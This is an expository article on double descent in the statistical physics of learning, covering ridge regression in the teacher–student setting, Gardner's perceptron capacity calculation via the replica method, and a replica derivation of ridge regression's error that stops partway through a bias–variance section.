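# Double descent in the statistical physics of learning: ridge regression, the Gardner calculation and the tie between parameters and input dimension

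## The learning problem and the quantities measured

Double descent is a pattern in how a learning machine's error on new data changes as its number of adjustable parameters grows. The error falls, climbs to a peak near the point where the machine can just fit all its training examples, and then falls again. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named the pattern in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2019. They found it in neural networks and in ensembles of decision trees, and contrasted it with the textbook view that a model with no training error will usually predict badly. By then, physicists had spent some thirty years calculating the errors of much simpler machines, and some of their curves had the same peak.

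### Teacher and student

The simplest of those machines performs linear regression. An input x is a list of D numbers, and the machine's prediction is a weighted sum of them. Physicists describe the task as imitation. A *teacher*, meaning a fixed rule with N weights w̄₁, …, w̄_N, gives each input the label

y = w̄₁x₁ + w̄₂x₂ + … + w̄_N x_N + ε,

where ε is random noise. A *student* of the same form, with adjustable weights w₁, …, w_N, receives P labelled examples and has to reproduce the teacher's labels on inputs outside that set. The teacher stands in for whatever regularity a real data set contains. Its advantage is that the right answer is available, so a theorist can calculate exactly how far the student is from it.

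The teacher and student each have one weight per input component, so the number of parameters N equals the input dimension D. Under this *coupling assumption*, changing N also changes D.

The *load* α = P/N is the number of examples per parameter. Each example gives one equation in the N unknown weights, so α is also the number of equations per unknown.

Inputs, teacher weights and noise are independent random draws with mean zero. Following Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, input components have variance 1/N, teacher weights have variance σ_w², and the label noise has variance σ². The factor 1/N keeps the average squared length of an input at one, so the noise-free part of the label has variance σ_w² and the signal-to-noise ratio is σ_w²/σ² at every N. Conventions differ slightly in older papers. Krogh and Hertz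 (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, gave the inputs variance one and divided the weighted sum by √N, which describes the same model. Sollich, in *Learning in large linear perceptrons and why the thermodynamic limit is relevant*, put a factor of one half in front of the squared error, so the error values there need doubling for comparison.

### Training error, generalisation error, excess error

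The *training error* is the average squared difference between label and prediction over the P examples. The *generalisation error* E_g is the expected squared difference on a new example. It takes a simple form here. On a new input the student misses the teacher's noise-free output by the sum of (w̄ᵢ − wᵢ)xᵢ. Squaring that sum produces cross terms, which average to zero because the input components are independent, and square terms, each of which carries the factor 1/N. Adding the noise on the new label gives

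E_g = (1/N) Σᵢ (wᵢ − w̄ᵢ)² + σ².

No student can remove the σ² term, even with unlimited data. Subtracting it leaves the *excess error*, which is the squared distance between student and teacher, per weight.

With σ_w² = 1 and σ² = 0.2, the signal-to-noise ratio is 5. A student that always predicts zero then has an excess error of about 1 and a generalisation error of about 1.2, while a perfect copy of the teacher has an excess error of 0 and a generalisation error of 0.2. An excess error above 1, which occurs near the peak, means that the trained student predicts worse than one that always predicts zero.

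### One solution or infinitely many

Least squares chooses the student weights that minimize the training error. Whether these weights are unique depends on the number of equations and the number of unknowns.

Suppose there are two weights and one example, with input (1, 1) and label 2 (ignoring the 1/N scaling). The student fits this example whenever w₁ + w₂ = 2, so every point on that line has zero training error, including (2, 0), (0, 2) and (5, −3). A second example whose input points in a different direction, say (1, −1) with label 0, leaves only the point (1, 1). If a third example has a noisy label, these weights will generally not fit it. No weights then fit all three examples, but exactly one choice of weights minimizes the total squared error.

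The same count holds in general. With random inputs and P at least N, the least-squares solution is unique. It fits every example exactly at P = N, but generally cannot when P exceeds N and the labels are noisy. With P below N, the exact solutions form a flat space of N − P dimensions. Krogh and Hertz described this space as a valley in the error surface. The student's weights can move along the valley floor without changing the training error, because the movement is at right angles to every training input.

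*Ridge regression* settles the choice by adding a penalty on long weight vectors. It minimises

Σ_μ (y^μ − w·x^μ)² + γ(w₁² + … + w_N²),

where μ runs over the P examples, w·x is the weighted sum and γ is a positive number. Physicists call the penalty weight decay, since in training by gradient descent it makes the weights shrink steadily unless the data hold them up. In the example with the single equation w₁ + w₂ = 2, the ridge solution has both weights equal to 2/(2 + γ). At γ = 1 that is 0.67, at γ = 0.01 it is 0.995, and as γ goes to zero the solution approaches (1, 1), the point on the line nearest the origin. This limit is the *minimum-norm solution*, the shortest of all the weight vectors that minimise the training error. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, call the procedure "ridgeless" regression for that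 reason. When P is at least N there is only one candidate, and the minimum-norm solution is ordinary least squares.

In matrix notation, let X be the N × P array with the inputs as its columns and y the row of labels. The ridge solution is

w = yXᵀ(XXᵀ + γI)⁻¹,

with I the identity matrix. The N × N matrix XXᵀ, which records how the input components vary together over the training set, has no inverse when P is below N. Adding γ to its diagonal supplies one.

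There are two reasons to single out the shortest solution. First, gradient descent finds it without a penalty term if the weights start at zero, because each update is a combination of training inputs and so never moves the weights in a direction orthogonal to all the inputs. Second, Krogh and Hertz showed that it is the best solution on average among those that minimize the training error. The examples carry no information about the teacher's weights in the directions orthogonal to the inputs, and those weights are as likely to be positive as negative. In each such direction, a guess of zero gives an error equal to the square of the teacher's component, and any other guess adds its own square to the average error.

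### Why the calculations take N and P to infinity

Two students with different random training sets of the same size end up with different weights and different errors. If the model is large, a theory can still predict the error without the details of the sample.

The squared length of a single input barely fluctuates when N is large, because it is a sum of many small independent terms. The sum has average one, and for Gaussian components its standard deviation is √(2/N), which is 0.14 at N = 100 and 0.014 at N = 10,000. The generalisation error also barely fluctuates, a property physicists call *self-averaging*, but this is harder to prove because the student's weights depend on all the examples at once. Sollich's version of the proof adds the examples one at a time and follows one average over the matrix XXᵀ + γI, from which the error can be derived. Each new example shifts this average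 by a predictable amount of order 1/N, plus an unpredictable part no larger than order 1/N^(3/2). After αN examples the unpredictable parts add up to at most order 1/√N, which vanishes as N grows, so almost every training set gives the same error in the limit of large N.

The idea comes from the study of matter, where the collective properties of systems such as magnets and superfluids are often insensitive to microscopic detail. According to Engel and Van den Broeck's *Statistical Mechanics of Learning*, the field's central hypothesis is that learning from examples is a collective property of this kind.

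If P goes to infinity while N stays fixed, as in much of classical statistics, the data determine every weight and E_g falls to σ². If N goes to infinity while P stays fixed, the fraction of directions covered by the examples goes to zero, and the excess error goes to σ_w², the excess error of a student that always predicts zero. Neither limit includes the region where the numbers of examples and parameters are about equal. Physicists therefore let both grow at fixed α and obtain a formula for the error in terms of α, γ and the two variances. Their tools include random matrix theory and the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials.

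Sollich calculated the leading correction to the infinite-size formula for finite N, which shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and used it to derive a critical size that N should comfortably exceed for the formula to hold. That size is below 5 whenever α is under 0.8 or over 1.72, for any noise level and any penalty. Models with a few tens or hundreds of weights therefore already follow the formula, except near α = 1, where Sollich's upper limit on the critical size grows without bound (it is 100 at α = 0.99). In simulations with N = 300 at loads of ½, 1 and 2, Advani and colleagues found excellent agreement between the predicted and measured errors over the course of training.

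### Typical error and worst-case bounds

Such a calculation predicts what will almost certainly happen, given the assumptions about inputs and teacher. Statistical learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies generalisation, more often proves upper bounds that hold for any data distribution. The best-known bounds use the VC dimension, a measure of how many examples a class of models can label in every possible way. Others use the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random labels.

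Worst-case and typical-case results can differ greatly for the linear student with P below N. The set of exact solutions is unbounded, so it contains students with zero training error and arbitrarily large generalisation error. A guarantee that must cover all of them on the strength of the training error alone is therefore worthless. The typical-case calculation concerns only the student that the training procedure selects, which can generalise quite well. *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses* (2019) compared the two approaches for teacher–student problems and found that the worst-case Rademacher bound fails to capture the typical behaviour. However, Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, used ideas from physics to prove bounds that are in many cases considerably tighter than those of VC theory and closer to the true shape of the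 learning curves.

The sharper answer depends on its assumptions. A formula for Gaussian inputs with independent components is not guaranteed to hold for photographs, whereas a distribution-free bound covers them too. The review *Techniques for mitigating overfitting in machine learning* points out that double descent does not refute the bounds, because they set only an upper limit and a curve can rise and fall beneath it.

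### The threshold, and two ways to draw the curve

The *interpolation threshold* is the point at which a model first has enough freedom to fit all its training examples exactly. For the linear student with noisy labels, this is α = 1. For the same linear problem with no penalty, Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, give a training error of σ²(1 − N/P) when examples outnumber parameters and zero when parameters outnumber examples. At α = 2 the training error is therefore half the noise variance, a sign that the student has already fitted part of the noise. Double descent is a test-error curve that peaks near the interpolation threshold and falls again beyond it. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, also apply the term to error that rises to a peak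 and falls again as training time increases, but the older calculations mostly concern the student at the end of training.

The meaning of "beyond" depends on what the horizontal axis shows. Belkin and colleagues held the training set fixed and enlarged the model. In one experiment, they used 10,000 training images of handwritten digits and increased the number of parameters N from far below 10,000 to far above it. The test error peaked at N = 10,000. In *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) call a plot of error against model size a *feature curve* when N counts features. They distinguish it from a *learning curve*, which shows the error of a fixed model as the number of examples P increases.

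A peak on a feature curve means that a somewhat larger model can predict worse, and a much larger one better again. A peak on a learning curve means that more data can make predictions worse. For example, a student with 100 weights will typically predict worse after fitting 100 noisy examples exactly than after fitting 50.

Physicists usually plot the error against α = P/N. The infinite-size formula depends on P and N only through this ratio, so the plot does not show whether a move to the right means more data for the same model or a smaller model for the same data. Models with more parameters than examples lie on the left, below α = 1. Li and Goldenfeld, like Hastie and colleagues, use the inverse ratio N/P, which puts these models on the right, as in the plots of Belkin and colleagues.

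## Gardner's calculation of how many examples a perceptron can fit

Counting equations and unknowns shows how many real-valued labels a linear student can fit exactly. This does not work for yes-or-no labels, because each one gives an inequality, which restricts the weights less than an equation does. In *The space of interactions in neural network models* (1988), Elizabeth Gardner calculated how many yes-or-no labels a perceptron can fit, and physicists later used her method to calculate generalisation errors.

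A *perceptron* computes the weighted sum w·x and outputs its sign, +1 or −1. Gardner was studying networks that store memories, and Mézard's *The space of interactions in neural networks* (1989) explains how these relate to the perceptron. In a network of N neurons, each in state +1 or −1, a pattern is stored if every neuron keeps its state given the states of the others. If the connections into different neurons are independent of one another, each neuron can be treated as a separate problem. The neuron's incoming connections are the weights, the pattern is the input, and the neuron's own state in that pattern is the label. Storing patterns of random bits therefore amounts to fitting random labels.

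### The Gardner volume

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no output, so Gardner fixed their length by requiring w₁² + … + w_N² = N. The possible students then form the surface of a sphere in N dimensions. If the input components have variance 1/N as before, w·x has variance one for every student on the sphere. A student fits example μ with margin κ if

y^μ (w·x^μ) ≥ κ.

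At κ = 0 this only requires the correct sign. A positive κ also requires the input to be some distance from the boundary between the two classes, so small changes to the input do not flip the output. The *Gardner volume* V is the fraction of the sphere on which all P conditions hold.

At κ = 0, each example cuts the sphere in half through its centre and rules out one half, so the remaining region shrinks with every cut. The *storage capacity* α_c(κ) is the load P/N at which, for large N, the remaining region disappears. *Pseudo quantum advantages in perceptron storage capacity* (2025) describes V as exponentially small in N below this load and decaying faster than exponentially above it.

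Physicists already had tools for analyzing networks whose neurons fluctuate while their random connections stay fixed. *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* (2013) describes Gardner's key conceptual advance as applying these tools to the connections, which now vary while the random training examples stay fixed.

### Why the logarithm needs averaging

At κ = 0, any given student gets each random label right with probability ½, so the average of V over training sets is 2^(−P). This holds at every load, even far above capacity, where V is zero for almost every training set. Rare training sets with unusually large V dominate the average, so we cannot tell from it that a capacity exists.

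Unlike V, ln V has fluctuations that are small compared with its size when N is large. Each example multiplies V by some factor, so ln V is a sum of P terms. At α = 0.847, Gardner's final formula gives a typical V of about e^(−0.694N), while the average V is e^(−0.587N). With 100 weights, the average is about 40,000 times the typical value.

### The replica method

Averaging ln V directly is hard, because the logarithm prevents the examples from being averaged one at a time. The replica method gets around this by using powers of V. For small n, Vⁿ = e^(n ln V) is close to 1 + n ln V, and so

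⟨ln V⟩ = lim(n→0) (1/n) ln⟨Vⁿ⟩,

where the angle brackets denote an average over training sets. The right-hand side is manageable when n is a whole number. Coolen (2019), in *The replica method and its applications in biomedical modelling and data analysis*, carries out the whole calculation for the perceptron.

When n is a whole number, Vⁿ is the probability that n weight vectors drawn independently at random from the sphere all fit the same training set. These vectors are copies, or *replicas*, of the student. Averaging over the data is simple if the replicas are held fixed. Because the examples are independent, the probability that every replica fits all P examples is the P-th power of the probability that every replica fits one example.

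On a single example, the n copies produce n weighted sums. When N is large these are Gaussian variables with variance one, and the covariance between the sums of copies a and b is

q_ab = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢᵃ wᵢᵇ.

This *overlap* is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. The average over data thus depends on the copies only through their n(n−1)/2 overlaps, a number that does not grow with N.

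It remains to count how many sets of copies have given overlaps. To leading order their share is (det q)^(N/2), where q is the n × n matrix of overlaps with ones on its diagonal. The average ⟨Vⁿ⟩ is then an integral over the overlaps of

exp{ N [ ½ ln det q + α ln p(q) ] },

where p(q) is the probability that all n sums reach κ on one example. The first term is largest when the copies are orthogonal, since there are more such arrangements. The second is larger when the copies are similar, since similar students tend to be right on the same examples. For large N, the overlaps with the best balance dominate the integral.

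The copies are interchangeable, which suggests that every pair has the same overlap q. This assumption is *replica symmetry*. Each sum is then √q·z + √(1−q)·t, where the Gaussian variable z is common to all the copies and t is a separate Gaussian variable for each. Let H(u) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds u. For a given z, each copy reaches κ with probability H((κ − √q z)/√(1−q)), and the n copies do so independently. The resulting formulas make sense for any n, not just whole numbers, and letting n go to zero gives

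(1/N)⟨ln V⟩ = min over q of { ½ ln(1−q) + ½ q/(1−q) + α ∫ Dz ln H((κ − √q z)/√(1−q)) }.

Here Dz is the standard Gaussian measure, e^(−z²/2) dz/√(2π). The maximum over overlaps has become a minimum because n(n−1)/2, the number of pairs, is negative when n is between 0 and 1.

Replica symmetry assumes that the overlap between two students picked at random from those that fit a given training set has a single typical value, q. Mézard obtained Gardner's result without replicas by using the *cavity method*, which adds one example and then one weight to a large system and calculates the response. In that derivation, the assumption is that the weights of a randomly chosen fitting student are only weakly correlated with each other, and so are its margins on different examples. The spherical model is a favourable case for this assumption because its solutions form a single convex region.

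### The capacity formula

With no examples, two random students are almost orthogonal and q is zero. As examples accumulate, the surviving region shrinks and q grows. At α = 0.847, q is about 0.504, so two fitting students typically form an angle of about 60°. When q reaches 1, the region has shrunk to a point and all the fitting students point in the same direction. The load at which this happens is the capacity.

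The formula simplifies near q = 1. Values of z above κ contribute almost nothing to the integral, because H is then close to 1. For z below κ, ln H is approximately −(κ − z)²/(2(1−q)). With t = −z, the expression to be minimised becomes

[ 1 − α ∫ from −κ to ∞ of (t+κ)² Dt ] / (2(1−q)).

If the square bracket is positive, the expression rises steeply near q = 1 and the minimum lies at a smaller q. If it is negative, the expression falls to minus infinity, which means that no student fits. The bracket changes sign at

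α_c(κ) = 1 / ∫ from −κ to ∞ of (t+κ)² Dt.

At κ = 0 the integral covers half of a Gaussian distribution with variance one, so it equals ½ and α_c(0) = 2. A perceptron can therefore fit random labels on up to twice as many examples as it has weights.

In the integral, z is the sum that the student would produce on an example left out of its training set, counted as positive when its sign is correct. If z is less than κ, the weights have to make up the shortfall κ − z. At capacity, the squared shortfalls of all P examples add up to N. With κ = 0, half of the random examples already have the correct sign and need no correction, and the other half have a mean squared shortfall of one.

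The capacity falls as the margin κ widens, to 0.96 at κ = 0.5, 0.52 at κ = 1 and 0.20 at κ = 2. The formula also gives the widest possible margin at a given load, for example 0.47 at α = 1. The student that achieves this margin is the *maximal-stability perceptron*, a forerunner of the support vector machine.

Thomas Cover had found the value 2 in the 1960s with a geometric argument. He counted how many of the 2^P ways to label P inputs a perceptron can reproduce. The proportion equals the probability of getting fewer than N heads in P − 1 tosses of a fair coin. The proportion is 1 up to P = N and exactly ½ at P = 2N. For N = 100 it is 93% at α = 1.8 and 9% at α = 2.2, and the drop becomes sharper as N grows. Gardner's method reproduces this threshold and gives the size of the solution region, the effect of a margin and the typical angle between solutions.

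Gardner's calculation can also be extended beyond capacity. In *Optimal storage properties of neural network models* (1988), Gardner and Bernard Derrida assigned each student an energy equal to the number of examples on which its margin falls short of κ. The lowest energy is zero below capacity, and above it the same kind of calculation gives the smallest number of examples a student can fail. Their last joint paper on the subject, *Three unfinished works on the optimal storage capacity of networks* (1989), appeared in a special journal issue in memory of Gardner, who had died in 1988.

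### What has been proved

The calculation derives a formula for whole n and uses it near n = 0. It also exchanges the limits n → 0 and N → ∞ and assumes replica symmetry. Mariya Shcherbina and Brunello Tirozzi proved the result rigorously in 2002. *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron* (Altschuler and Tikhomirov, 2024) states it for κ = 0 and Gaussian inputs. In that case, the fluctuations of (1/N) ln V vanish as N grows, and its average converges to Gardner's formula at every load below 2 and goes to minus infinity at every load above 2.

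*Fl RDT based ultimate lowering of the negative spherical perceptron capacity* (2023) reports that Gardner's predictions for the capacity and the volume have been proved for every κ ≥ 0. Stojnic (2013), in *Another look at the Gardner problem*, derived many of these results more simply. The problem is harder when κ is negative, which allows inputs to lie slightly on the wrong side of the boundary, because the solution region is no longer convex. Gardner's formula then gives only an upper bound on the capacity.

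Replica symmetry fails if each weight can only be +1 or −1. Gardner and Derrida's replica-symmetric calculation for this case gave a capacity of 4/π, or about 1.27, but the capacity cannot exceed 1. There are 2^N such students, and each example rules out half of them on average, so the expected number left after P examples is 2^(N−P), which is tiny once α exceeds 1. Krauth and Mézard proposed 0.833 in 1989, and thirty years later Ding and Sun proved that the capacity is at least this large, subject to some numerical assumptions.

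Altschuler and Tikhomirov used the volume formula for the sphere to prove an upper bound of 0.847 on the capacity of students with ±1 weights. At that load, the surviving fraction of the sphere is typically smaller than 2^(−N). All 2^N of these students lie on the sphere, and by symmetry each is as likely to survive as a random point on it, so the expected number of survivors goes to zero.

### Exact values need more weights than signs

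Bollé, Kühn and van Mourik (1993) applied Gardner's method to perceptrons with continuous outputs in *Optimal capacity of graded-response perceptrons*. A perceptron can match real-valued labels exactly only up to P = N, as in linear regression. Even when the labels are random values of +1 and −1, a student can fit only N examples if its weighted sum must equal the label, compared with 2N if the sum only needs the right sign.

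The factor of two comes from the shortfalls. An exact label requires a correction when the sum is too large as well as when it is too small, so the integral runs over the whole Gaussian distribution. If h is the required sum, Bollé and colleagues' formula for the capacity is

α_c = 1/(1 + ⟨h²⟩).

For labels of ±1 this gives ½ rather than 1, because the calculation keeps the weights on the sphere of squared length N. Requiring only the correct sign needs some such restriction on length, but requiring an exact output does not. The shortest fitting vector has a squared length per weight of α⟨h²⟩/(1 − α), which reaches the sphere's value of 1 at α = 1/(1 + ⟨h²⟩). At higher loads every fitting vector is too long for the sphere, though fitting vectors still exist up to α = 1. For labels of ±1, the squared length per weight of the shortest one grows to 9 at α = 0.9 and 99 at α = 0.99. This growth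 also contributes to the error peak of linear regression.

A fitting criterion can fall anywhere between matching exact values and matching only signs. Bollé and colleagues allowed the output to miss its label by a set tolerance and found that the capacity never decreases as the tolerance increases. For labels spread evenly between −1 and 1, and an S-shaped output function of the best steepness, the capacity is 1 at zero tolerance and grows without limit as the tolerance approaches 1. At a tolerance of 1, a student that always outputs zero fits every label. A model's interpolation threshold therefore depends on what counts as fitting the data, as well as on the number of weights.

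### From random labels to a teacher

A student perceptron that has fitted random labels still gets half of new random labels wrong, because there is no rule to learn. *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* (1989) instead studied labels from a teacher perceptron, y = sign(w̄·x), with noise in some of the examples.

Without noise, the teacher fits every example, so the volume V never reaches zero at κ = 0 and there is no finite capacity. Each example cuts away part of the surviving region, but always on the side away from the teacher, so the region shrinks around the teacher.

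The replica calculation needs only a small change. Suppose the teacher is equally likely to be any point on the sphere. The probability that it produces a given set of labels is then the volume V for those labels. Averaging over teachers therefore weights each set of labels by V, whereas Gardner's calculation weights all sets equally. The quantity to average becomes V·Vⁿ, so the teacher acts as one additional copy, and the total number of copies goes to one as n goes to zero.

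If a student is picked at random from the surviving region, its overlap with the teacher is the same as its overlap with another such student. Two perceptrons at an angle θ disagree on a fraction θ/π of random inputs, so the student's generalisation error is

E_g = (1/π) arccos q,

where E_g is now the probability of a wrong answer. It falls from ½ towards zero as q rises from 0 towards 1. In Gardner's problem q reaches 1 at a finite load, where the solutions run out. Here it approaches 1 only as α goes to infinity, and its value at each load gives a learning curve.

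When weights are restricted to ±1, the region shrinks differently. According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), exponentially many students fit the teacher's labels below a load of about 1.245, and only the teacher does above it. At a load of 1, random labels are already impossible to fit, but many wrong students still fit every label from a teacher.

A teacher need not be a perceptron of the same kind as the student. In *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992) also studied unrealizable rules, which no student with the given architecture can reproduce perfectly.

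### The two roles of N

In the replica formula, the factor N in front of ½ ln det q is the number of weights, which measures how much room there is for different students. In the average over data, N is the input dimension. The weighted sums are Gaussian because each adds up many independent input components, and their covariance equals the overlap of the weight vectors because each weight multiplies its own input component. The coupling assumption N = D makes the number of weights equal to the input dimension.

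For random labels, the number of weights sets the capacity, provided that the weights act on sufficiently different quantities. Cover's count applies whenever no N of the P input vectors are linearly dependent, so the N numbers in each vector could be nonlinear functions of an original input with far fewer components. But a perceptron that receives each of its D input components twice can still fit only 2D random examples, even though it has 2D weights, because each pair of weights acts as one.

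If the teacher has the same form as the student, N is also the number of unknowns in the rule. Increasing N at fixed P gives the student more freedom to fit the examples but also more to learn.

### Mixing rules with facts

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) combines Gardner's problem with the teacher–student problem. Each training input receives a random label with probability f and the teacher's label otherwise. The random labels represent facts that don't follow a rule, like the irregular past tense "went" among regular forms such as "jumped". The model reduces to Gardner's at f = 1 and to the teacher–student perceptron at f = 0.

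The training data do not show which labels are facts. They are the same as data from a noisy teacher that gives the wrong label with probability f/2, and only the scoring differs. The generalisation error is the probability that the student disagrees with the teacher's rule on a new input. The *memorisation error* is the fraction of the facts in the training set that the trained student gets wrong. A student that treats the facts as noise can have a low generalisation error but not a low memorisation error.

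Farné and colleagues first consider a linear student with a very small ridge penalty. If it minimises the squared error, it recalls all the facts up to α = 1, whatever their share f of the labels. If it minimises the hinge loss, which penalises an example only when its margin is below 1, the limit depends on f. The limit is 2 when all labels are random, as Gardner found. Their equation gives about 2.2 when half of the labels are facts and 3.8 when a tenth are. The limit goes to infinity as f goes to zero, where the teacher sets all the labels.

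However, the linear student cannot make both errors low, whatever the penalty. A student with exactly the teacher's weights gets half of the facts wrong, since the facts are unrelated to the rule. To recall more of them, it has to move its weights away from the teacher's, which increases its error on new inputs.

A model with many more weights than input dimensions can do better. Farné and colleagues study random-feature models, which are two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer. They concentrate on the limit of infinitely many features, known as kernel regression. In one comparison, a tenth of the labels were facts, which are random labels, and α was about 2.2. The lowest generalisation error any method could achieve was 0.2008. They compared the linear student with two kernel models, one built from ReLU features (which replace negative values with zero) and one from a smooth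 step function called erf. With squared error and the best penalty for each, all three reached 0.2084, but only the ReLU kernel could fit the random labels almost perfectly while still generalising well.

The formula for the kernels explains this. Two different random inputs in high dimension are nearly orthogonal, so only the linear part of the kernel matters between them. The nonlinear part contributes only when the model is evaluated on a training input, so it can fit that input's label with almost no direct effect on other predictions. Under squared error, it affects predictions on new inputs in the same way as an additional ridge penalty on a linear student. This built-in penalty has relative size 0.36 for the ReLU kernel and 0.09 for the erf kernel. The ReLU model can therefore fit every label and still predict new inputs like a linear student with a substantial penalty.

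Farné and colleagues also ran a version of the task on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Models with a fixed kernel showed the same trade-off. The trade-off was much weaker in deeper networks, which learn their features from the data. These networks still recalled the facts, and they generalised better.

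## The replica calculation of the error of ridge regression

Gardner's method measures the set of weight vectors that fit the examples, whereas ridge regression selects the single vector that minimises the penalised squared error. Physicists use the same method to find the quantity of interest, this vector's distance from the teacher, after giving every weight vector a probability that falls as its penalised error rises. *Replica Method for the Machine Learning Theorist* (Bordelon, Shan and colleagues, 2021) works through the problem as a tutorial example. *Four lectures on Statistical Physics of Learning* (Loureiro, 2024) derives the result as a special case of a wider class of models.

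### The penalised error as an energy

Let the energy of a weight vector be half its penalised squared error:

U(w) = ½ [ Σ_μ (y^μ − w·x^μ)² + γ(w₁² + … + w_N²) ].

The *Gibbs distribution* of statistical physics gives each vector the probability density

p(w) = e^(−βU(w)) / Z, with Z = ∫ e^(−βU(w)) dw.

Here β is the inverse temperature. The probability spreads over many weight vectors when β is small and concentrates on the ridge solution, which minimises U, as β goes to infinity. The normalising constant Z, or *partition function*, takes the place of the Gardner volume.

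Temperature can also describe a real training procedure. Dunmur (1994), in *Statistical Mechanics, Generalisation and Regularisation of Neural Network Models*, considered gradient descent with random noise added at every step. After long training, the student's weights follow the Gibbs distribution, with a temperature set by the strength of the noise.

For ridge regression, U is quadratic in the weights, so the Gibbs distribution is Gaussian, with the ridge solution as its mean and (XXᵀ + γI)⁻¹/β as its covariance. Raising the temperature spreads the students more widely around the ridge solution but does not move the mean.

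The typical distance between student and teacher follows from the average of ln Z over training sets. Averaging Z itself, which physicists call the annealed approximation, is simpler but can mislead because rare training sets dominate the average, as they do for the Gardner volume. With a positive penalty and at low temperature, nearly all the labels in these rare sets are close to zero, so a student with zero weights fits them and incurs no penalty. The annealed approximation therefore predicts zero weights at every load as β goes to infinity. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby found that it works very well for perceptrons learning a rule they can reproduce perfectly, but generally gives the wrong learning curve for unrealizable rules.

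### Averaging over inputs and noise

As before, the replica method replaces ln Z by powers Zⁿ. Take n copies of the student, w¹, …, wⁿ, all facing the same training set. On an example with input x and label noise ε, copy a misses the label by

r_a = y − wᵃ·x = (w̄ − wᵃ)·x + ε.

Hold the copies fixed and draw x and ε at random. For large N, the n misses are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and their covariances depend on the weight vectors only through the overlaps

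R_a = (1/N) wᵃ·w̄ and q_ab = (1/N) wᵃ·wᵇ.

R_a is the overlap of copy a with the teacher, and q_ab is the overlap of two copies with each other. The diagonal entry q_aa is the squared length of copy a per weight. Gardner fixed this length at one, but ridge regression leaves it free. The teacher's squared length per weight is σ_w². Multiplying out the product of two misses gives

C_ab = ⟨r_a r_b⟩ = σ² + σ_w² − R_a − R_b + q_ab.

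The noise variance σ² appears in every entry because all the copies see the same noisy label.

The average of exp(−½β Σ_a r_a²) over one example is a standard Gaussian integral, equal to det(I + βC)^(−1/2). The P examples are independent, so they contribute the P-th power of this factor.

It remains to count the weight vectors with given overlaps. Remove from each copy the part that points along the teacher. The remaining parts have overlaps q_ab − R_aR_b/σ_w². To leading order, the volume of weight vectors with these overlaps grows as the determinant of that n × n matrix raised to the power N/2. The average ⟨Zⁿ⟩ is then an integral over the overlaps of

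exp{ (N/2) [ ln det(q_ab − R_aR_b/σ_w²) − α ln det(I + βC) − βγ Σ_a q_aa ] }.

This integral has the same structure as Gardner's, with a count of the available students and a factor for how well they fit the data. It adds only a penalty on their length. For large N, the overlaps that best balance these terms again dominate the integral.

### Solving for the overlaps

The copies are interchangeable, so replica symmetry assumes that each has the same overlap R with the teacher and each pair has the same overlap q. A copy's overlap with itself, q_aa, is a little larger than q because the copies scatter around a common centre. This scatter shrinks in proportion to the temperature, so we can write q_aa = q + χ/β. The whole system is then described by R, q and χ.

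A matrix with a + b on its diagonal and b everywhere else has a simple determinant. As n goes to zero, its logarithm divided by n tends to ln a + b/a. Both determinants above have this form, and the replica method gives

(2/N)⟨ln Z⟩ = ln(χ/β) + β(q − R²/σ_w²)/χ − α[ ln(1+χ) + β(σ² + e)/(1+χ) ] − βγq − γχ,

up to a constant, where

e = σ_w² − 2R + q.

Multiplying out the squared distance (1/N) Σᵢ (wᵢ − w̄ᵢ)² for the ridge solution gives the same expression, so e is its excess error.

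The correct values of R, q and χ make this formula stationary. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives 1/χ = γ + α/(1+χ), or

χ = 1/(γ + α/(1+χ)).

The derivative with respect to R gives

R = σ_w² αχ/(1+χ) = σ_w²(1 − γχ),

where the second form uses the equation for χ. The derivative with respect to χ gives

q = R²/σ_w² + αχ²(σ² + e)/(1+χ)².

Substituting R and q into the definition of e leaves

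e = γ²χ²σ_w² + αχ²(σ² + e)/(1+χ)².

The error appears on both sides, and solving for it gives

e = χ²[ γ²σ_w² + ασ²/(1+χ)² ] / [ 1 − αχ²/(1+χ)² ].

The inverse temperature β drops out of all these equations because the energy is quadratic, so the Gibbs distribution has the same centre at every temperature. A single student drawn at temperature 1/β has an excess error of e + χ/β, and the second term vanishes as β goes to infinity. Dunmur measured the error of such a randomly drawn student, whereas Bruce and Saad had measured the error of the average student. For ridge regression, the average student is the ridge solution, so its excess error is e at any temperature.

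### The response χ

Physicists call χ a *response*. Suppose a small constant force h pushes on one weight, which subtracts h times that weight from the energy. The value of the weight at the energy minimum then shifts by χh on average. In matrix terms, χ is the average diagonal entry of (XXᵀ + γI)⁻¹.

The inverse, 1/χ, is the stiffness with which the penalty and the data hold a weight in place. The penalty contributes γ. If all the other weights were frozen, the data would contribute α, the sum of P squared input components, each with mean 1/N. But the other weights can adjust, which reduces the data's contribution to α/(1+χ). This is why χ appears on both sides of its equation.

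The factor 1 + χ also relates errors on training examples to errors on new ones. Suppose the student misses a new example by r. Adding the example to the training set and retraining reduces the miss to r/(1+χ). The training error is therefore

(σ² + e)/(1+χ)²,

which is the generalisation error divided by (1+χ)². A large response means that the student bends easily to fit each example, so its training error says little about its error on new inputs.

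### Bias and variance in the error formula

Averaged over many training sets, each weight of the ridge solution equals the teacher's weight multiplied by 1 − γχ. The average student thus falls short of the teacher by a fraction γχ, and the square of this shortfall gives the term γ²χ²σ_w², which statisticians call the squared bias.

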